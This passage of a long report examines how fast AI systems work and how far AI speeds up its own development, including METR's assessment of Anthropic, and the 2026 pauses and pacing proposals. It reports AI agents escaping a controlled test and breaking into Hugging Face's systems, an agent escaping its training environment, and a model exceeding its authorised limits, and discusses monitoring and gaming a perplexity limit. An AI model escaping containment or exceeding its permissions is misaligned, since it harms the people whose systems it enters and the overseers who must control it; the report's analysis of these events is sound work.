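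But these ratios are not speed-up factors, because people do most of their thinking without putting it into words. Models that reason before they answer have to write down much of their thinking, which can take many tokens. Suppose a person solves a problem in ten minutes and a model needs 75,000 tokens. At 750 tokens a second, the model takes 100 seconds, a speed-up factor of 6. At 60 tokens a second, it takes nearly 21 minutes, about twice as long as the person, even though it writes 45 times as fast as the person types.

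The quality of the answer matters too. Gemma, the model in the bottom row, scores 19 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, while Grok 4.6 scores 44. If Gemma cannot solve a problem at all, it has no speed-up factor on that problem, like the sped-up dog mind in Vinge's example.

Customers may also use some of the extra speed to get better answers instead of faster ones. Sean Lie, a co-founder of Cerebras, argues that a model running 30 times faster has time for more than ten times as much reasoning, checking or use of other software before the user loses patience. A customer who used the speed this way would wait about as long as before.

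### How much of the speed reaches finished work

Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work, such as legal briefs and engineering reports. Er reports that Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times faster from start to finish, with no loss of quality. The comparison was with "GPT 5.6 Sol" in Codex, and Cerebras did not name the service tier. If it was Standard, the model was writing up to 14 times faster, and Amdahl's law gives the share of the original time, p, that went on writing:

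5.6 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/14), so p ≈ 0.88

So about 88% of the job went 14 times faster and the other 12%, such as opening files and running programs, took as long as before. A one-hour job would then divide up like this:

| | Writing | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.1 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Ultrafast | 3.8 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Instant writing | 0 | 6.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

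Even a model that wrote instantly would finish the hour's work only 8.7 times faster. With Ultrafast, nearly two thirds of the remaining time goes on things other than writing.

The calculation depends heavily on which service was the baseline for the 5.6-fold gain that Cerebras reported. OpenAI also sells an intermediate service, Fast mode, and its *Fast mode for API Customers* gives the speed as up to 2.5 times Standard. Ultrafast is 5.6 times as fast as Fast mode, so if Fast mode was the baseline, writing would account for the whole job. That is hard to believe of tasks that involve other software, so Standard is the likelier baseline. But Ultrafast's speed of 14 times Standard is a maximum. If the actual increase in writing speed was tenfold, writing made up about 91% of the job, and instant writing would make the job 11 times faster.

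Cerebras also ran Sol Ultrafast and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Sol finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or about 16 seconds a question, and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes. Cerebras says Sol writes 11 times faster than Fable 5, but it finished the exam only seven times faster. That difference is weak evidence of time lost to overheads, because the two models may have written different amounts for each question.

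On longer tasks, models also have to wait for web pages, other programs and people who must approve the next step. A more capable model can finish such tasks sooner without producing tokens any faster. OpenAI simulated how long its models take on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Astra's ordinary writing speed seems to be no higher than Sol's, so it probably saved time by taking fewer steps or writing less.

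Independent evidence of how quickly models finish whole tasks is harder to find than measurements of token speed. Artificial Analysis publishes a time per task, but its *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this is the number of tokens a task uses divided by the model's output speed. This is useful for comparing models that write different amounts, but it leaves out time spent waiting for other software. In 2025, Reyna Abhyankar and colleagues timed computer-use agents on the original OSWorld and found that they could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes. Even the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones. Later agents are much more capable, but the study still shows that a system that writes many times faster than a person can take longer to finish a task.

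Amodei had written that the physical world or other software might hold a fast model back. The evidence supports his range of 10 to 100 times human speed for writing, but nobody has shown that models finish long, varied work that much faster than capable people at the same quality. They probably do on some short tasks that consist almost entirely of text. By the GDPval figures, a model that matched an expert's pace on Standard would be 5.6 times as fast as the expert on Ultrafast, and one that was twice as fast on Standard would be about 11 times as fast.

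Software companies are also trying to shorten the waiting. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of OpenAI's September event, says OpenAI had made calls to other software more than 30% faster. If that took 30% off everything except writing in the example above, the Ultrafast job would take 8.6 minutes instead of 10.7. Doubling the writing speed again would save slightly less time.

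### The price of a faster answer

Customers pay a large premium for these services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a Standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Fast mode costs twice as much. 凤凰网 reports that Ultrafast costs six times the Standard price, which would make output $300 per million tokens. At 300 tokens a second, an hour of continuous output would then cost about $324. OpenAI's new $500-a-month plan is its only individual plan that includes Ultrafast. Xiaomi charges a smaller premium, three times its normal price for about ten times the speed.

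A customer with six separate jobs could run six Standard copies of Astra at once and finish in about the time Ultrafast would take to do the jobs one after another, for a sixth of the price. Ultrafast makes sense only when the steps of a single job depend on one another and delay is harmful, as when an engineer is trying to find out why a website has failed. Er similarly recommends Ultrafast for the few problems where time matters most and Standard for running routine tasks in parallel.

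Even then, the price rises more than the speed of the whole job. If writing takes up 88% of the time, as it may on GDPval, writing six times faster makes the job about 3.8 times faster, while the customer pays six times as much for the tokens.

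## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development, 2025–2026

AI companies also use their own models for research, and the speed explosion depends on how much they gain from this. The 1996 argument works only if each generation of machines shortens the wait for the next. AI could shorten it through a hardware loop, in which it helps design better chips that factories then make, or through a software loop, in which it helps find better ways to train and run models on existing chips.

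### The delays in each loop

A new AI chip takes roughly two to three years to design. Processing a wafer at an advanced factory then takes about three months, and packaging and testing take another month or two. If design takes 30 months and manufacture takes five, AI that did all the design work instantly would shorten the cycle only sevenfold, from 35 months to five. If the new chips also needed a new factory, the wait would be far longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

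The software loop is much quicker. A large training run takes weeks or months, but researchers can test many ideas on small models in hours or days and use a better method as soon as they find it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At that pace, a developer could repeat the loop several times while one wafer order was being designed, made and installed.

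AlphaEvolve, the Google system described earlier, has made small contributions to both loops. Google said in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one operation used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. It had also removed some unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's future AI chips. Engineers could use the faster operation immediately, but they could not use the simpler circuit until the chip was made.

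Software improvements can make a model more capable, or cheap enough to run that a company can afford more copies, without making it think faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the chips available to run models increase about 2.5-fold. Together these could increase the number of AI workers 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows about 4%. As in Solomonoff's model, the gain would come from more researchers rather than faster ones.

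### What METR measured inside Anthropic

For a long time, outsiders had to rely mainly on the companies' own accounts of the software loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, was already at Anthropic investigating this.

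METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on computing, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models.

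The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post that replots METR's data, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. The speedup is in points gained per year, which doesn't show that the models became twice as useful.

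The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond tasks that a computer can mark to "messy" ones (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

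METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but nobody could measure this directly, because there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare Anthropic with. Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and its own 2025 experiment supports that view. Programmers in the experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

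Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. For now, readers have to trust METR's judgement on what caused the acceleration, which is the most important point.

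### Whether Anthropic's own figures disagree

Anthropic repeatedly said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. In April 2026 it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate published that month with Claude Opus 5.5 was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

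| Estimate | What it describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Overall progress, due to AI | "Well short of" 2 |
| Anthropic, August (public report) | Research, due to AI | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, September (Opus 5.5) | Pace of progress | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 document | Pace of progress | 1.7 |
| METR, November | Growth of the index, from all causes | 1.9 |
| METR, November, counting only AI's 80% share | Growth of the index, due to AI | About 1.7 |

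The last row is 80% of the increase over the old rate. The rate rose by 0.9 to 1.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. By METR's central figures, AI on its own had not quite doubled Anthropic's pace, so the two organisations' numbers don't conflict. METR also used newer data, and Infobae explains that METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

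They do disagree about how Anthropic described the situation to the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the private version of the August report put the central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. A reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

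The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

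AI progress had already sped up once, before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this kind of training. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and then stayed about constant, as OpenAI's had. So Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the training a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing the research, because the AI of 2024 was not good enough.

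METR's evidence on training compute doesn't rule out a delayed benefit from reasoning training, since a company could move computing from one kind of training to another without increasing the total any faster. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But the delayed benefit becomes a less natural explanation the longer the fast progress lasts, and METR had seen three more models that the public had not.

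A single large jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up after scoring poorly on the index, or might have made one unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it was much bigger, but METR's finding on compute counts against the training compute explanation. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits METR's data well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and with so few models it is hard to tell a single jump from faster growth.

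### Whether scarce computing limits the gain

Researchers need chips for their experiments as well as time to think. If AI makes thinking ten times faster but the number of chips stays the same, progress may speed up by much less than ten times.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this to explain why Anthropic's staff could be more than twice as productive when the company was not progressing twice as fast. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by

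8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

He lowered this to about 2.5, since some of the new code may be wordier or less useful. To get from researchers to the whole company, he used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is the increase in researchers' output and C the increase in computing:

progress = L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same amount of computing, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output raises progress only about 1.8 times. To double it, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive. Worked backwards, METR's 1.7 for AI's contribution requires an increase of about 2.6, which is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring. The 12-fold gain that employees reported in October would have raised progress 3.9 times. (Some of that gap may be delay, because October's best model had had little time to improve any finished one.)

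This formula has no ceiling, and an economist could object that it makes thinking and computing too easy to substitute for each other. If every idea needs a test of a fixed size, beyond some point extra researchers only lengthen the queue for chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 in Greenblatt's formula, while estimates for labour and equipment in ordinary industries are often about 0.5. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights and holds computing constant.

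| Increase in researchers' output | Progress if elasticity is 1 | If it is 0.83 | If it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 14 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 54 | 2.2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers would little more than double the pace, much as in Amdahl's law. But at a threefold gain, which is near the present level, the three columns are almost the same, so METR's measurement can't settle the dispute even if it is exactly right.

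Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to the economic argument in 2025. He doubted that estimates from other industries apply to AI research, especially when they are extended to thousands of times more labour than anyone has observed. He also pointed out that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve, so the same chips can run more of them, and that able researchers would choose more informative tests. This reply is strong if small experiments can show what will work in a large model, but much weaker if researchers have to test each idea on a model close to the largest, because those tests grow with the models.

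There is little direct evidence, and it depends on whether experiments must grow with the leading models. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the leading models, the same data implied that the two were complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

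A developer could test this more directly by giving some teams much more AI help and others more chips, then comparing how far each group reduced the cost of training. It could also check how often ideas that succeed in small models fail in large ones. METR saw private data on experiments and found no evidence of a serious shortage of computing power over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic removed the details.

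### Why a faster pace is not yet a runaway

A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new rate. In the speed argument, a runaway required each doubling of speed to be less than twice as hard as the last. Scarce computing makes the condition stricter. If better software doubles the output of AI researchers who do all the thinking, but gives them no more experiments, Greenblatt's formula raises progress by only

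2<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.46

The next doubling then has to be less than 46% harder than the last. If the same improvement also halves the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson expects, the limit goes back to 100%.

In July 2026 METR published a note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new economic model of whether the feedback from AI speeding up its own development could sustain itself. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to do so. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. People still did much of the work, so better AI raised only part of the research effort. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human involvement, less than a year away. That extrapolation requires the pace to keep rising, but the public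 data show one increase followed by a roughly steady pace.

### What the speed explosion still lacks

There is now reasonable, though disputed, evidence from software development at one company that AI shortens the time needed to develop better AI. No comparable measurement shows that AI has shortened the full cycle of designing and making a chip, where most of the remaining delay would be in the factory.

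The speed explosion also requires machines to do all of the research. METR heard from Anthropic's staff that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. According to Global News, Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to in the near future. (Anthropic had by then adopted a waiting period meant to slow this loop.)

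The premise with the least support is that each generation thinks faster. Anthropic's index measures which problems a model can solve, not how long it takes. A model could gain 29 points in a year while generating tokens at the same speed. If that happened every year, AI would become much more capable without becoming faster, which is closer to what Good predicted in 1965 than to Yudkowsky's four lines.

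## Pauses, waiting periods and proposed limits on superintelligence, July–December 2026

In the second half of 2026, some of the companies using AI to speed up their research also tried to slow it down. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models and training runs, and asked for rules that would slow their rivals too. These measures included pauses, which halt training, testing or release for a time, and pacing, which slows the growth of AI ability without halting it.

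### OpenAI's two training pauses

Some of the pressure came from employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports 1,134 signatures. The open letter of 2023 had come mainly from people outside the companies, but the employees who signed this one would have to slow down their own work.

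In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause it had made in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise on problems. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. According to Cyprus Mail, OpenAI admitted moments before the launch that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems.

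The second pause was broader. In September an agent escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was training it, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and around the same time OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper model that performed nearly as well.

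On 30 November OpenAI wrote about the September pause in the past tense and said it had come at "a real competitive cost", but did not say when it ended. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a graph that OpenAI published on 22 November, with data points for GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model. OpenAI had therefore probably resumed some training by late November, unless it had finished the main training of both models before the pause.

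### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published his essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. His two reasons were faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because he didn't know what researchers would have done with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. His argument about research is reasonable, but the 2023 letter had also asked for time to agree on safety rules,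 and developers still had no common rules three years later.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes a later passage in which Amodei says that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, because the lead gives them room to slow down. He thought a global pause was unlikely.

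Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Financial Express's *We must slow the pace* also reports that Musk said Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported giving outside firms access. Evaluators let each company see what the others are doing, which matters a great deal if the race is an assurance game, but they do not slow development by themselves. thezvi later complained that the companies had not given evaluators the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

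Two other chief executives disagreed. Zuckerberg argued that each company should set its own pace, because it would be liable for any harm its models caused. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, rejected a pause and said that more powerful systems were essential to the technology's progress.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies that want to limit AI's ability need an agreed way to measure it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

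log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + ... + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 50% and the second 12.5%. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is e<sup>1.39</sup>, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

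OpenAI calculates its scores on material from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The table gives OpenAI's published figures, including those in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each score into the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
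|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki's argument rests on how much changed over this narrow range. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He doubts that research on monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, with others to follow, and to cross it only after reaching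 a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring models. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's practice of checking the reasoning that models write down.

Unlike the caps on computing in Aguirre's plan and the draft treaty, a perplexity limit would not get weaker as training methods improve, because it applies to the result of training. Developers track the score throughout a training run and could stop when it reached the limit. But inspectors could not check a perplexity score without access to the model, whereas they can count chips from outside a company.

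Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Developers use different training data, tests and ways of dividing text into tokens, which makes their scores hard to compare. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total of 200 for −ln p, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 0.8 and 1.0. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that answered long-standing mathematical questions. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set and method of dividing text. It reported a score of 0.819 for its own model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggested that other companies might compare scores per byte of text instead.

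The score also doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about, and its lowest possible value is unknown, because some of the choices in a text are unpredictable however intelligent the reader. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.65, but only 13% if it is 0.3. Developers setting a limit would not know how large an improvement they were allowing.

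The most serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pre-training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and taught its models to reason in between. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well, and the limit would have to rely heavily on them.

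A perplexity limit would also not restrict speed. A company could run a permitted model ten times faster, or run ten times as many copies, without changing the model's score. The faster model could do more reasoning before each deadline, so it would be more capable in practice while staying within the limit. A developer that wanted to continue past the limit would have a reason to make its model's score look worse, which is much easier than making it look better.

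Other researchers doubted the figures themselves. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how it took the measurements. thezvi thought this was unlikely, but possible because OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

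### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it had been perfectly designed to share human aims. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

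Altman and Brockman gave no number for the first limit. Constantin notes that they also didn't say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. They favoured perplexity as the measure, but it is a poor guide to how far a machine is ahead of people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. Human-level perplexity is therefore in the range of models that could barely write a good paragraph, and a limit "relative to people" would need some other comparison.

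The proposal still goes further than OpenAI's position in 2023, when its leaders suggested limiting how much AI could improve each year but doubted that anyone could stop it. A limit on the level of ability stops progress at that level until someone meets the conditions for passing it. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

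But the stop would come somewhere above human level. They called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, and said the question for society was how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. None of the leading developers that called for restraint in these months proposed staying at human level.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On the same day, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not going well enough by January. According to Global News, the delay freed staff to find and fix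 more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

The other measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it later.

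Amodei wanted Congress to require a much longer wait for every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one, and he compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. His proposed law would also require risk assessments, independent testing and resident evaluators, and would let the government block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

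Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would discover that he was wrong, and would also like him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. The answer would be useful because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on what other countries do.

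In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal promise to pause, so these measures are evidence that it will hold back somewhat without any promise from its rivals. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for an industry in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he had written that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

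*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's personal blog Tech Trenches, is much more critical. It argues that outsiders cannot check the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It adds that the delay was not news, because the company had disclosed it to investors on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that the schedule probably did change, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But Anthropic continued to release products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement in the same prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

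The blogger has a similar complaint about the 14 days. Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and it has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the new model. Evaluators inside the company could check, but they would need to be given the records.

### How much time the delays would buy

A waiting period does to software what a factory does to chips, because it sets a minimum time between generations. If every new model has to wait 14 days before it can help with the next, no more than 26 generations can fit into a year, even if the research and training take no time at all. With a wait of 60 days the maximum is six, and with 90 days it is four. If each generation doubled the speed of the last, 26 generations would increase it 67 million times and four would increase it 16 times. (Nobody expects generations like these, but they show why the length of the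 wait matters.)

The delay in practice would be smaller than this suggests, because older models can continue the research while a new one waits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated this delay with a simulation of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones: a system that fully automates AI research and is as good at it as the best humans, and a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

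| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make a series of smaller improvements and use each one immediately. The second row assumes the developer keeps the 14-day rule for the whole period of rapid progress. All the figures are medians of wide ranges and depend on a model of events that nobody has yet observed.

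In both rows, the waiting period delays the first milestone by about its own length and the second by up to twice that. Each new model has its own waiting period, so the delays add up, but not by much.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pre-training puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment, however, and 18,000 repairs may matter more than the two or three days gained. But if delaying a training run by a week delays dangerous capabilities by less than a day, developers who want more time will also have to slow research. Lifland therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for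 AI research, combined with a longer waiting period.

### Calls for a full stop

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices it could become very small. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligence safe.

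How long the United States could pause alone depends on its lead over China. According to the summary of Amodei's essay in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With that lead, the country could wait a few months and stay ahead, but not many years, so anyone who thinks many years are necessary has to bring China into the agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

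Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, favours stopping without waiting for anyone else. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the companies to a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff nearby. He had earlier described Amodei as proposing to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when he said the only safe choice was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the proposed speed from 50 to 85.

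To support this, he calculates that if people would lose control of AI after six more generations, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that loss by 84 days. He considers these assumptions optimistic, since there may be fewer generations left and research may continue during each wait. AI Futures' figure of about four weeks, though for a different milestone, suggests that he was right to expect a shorter delay.

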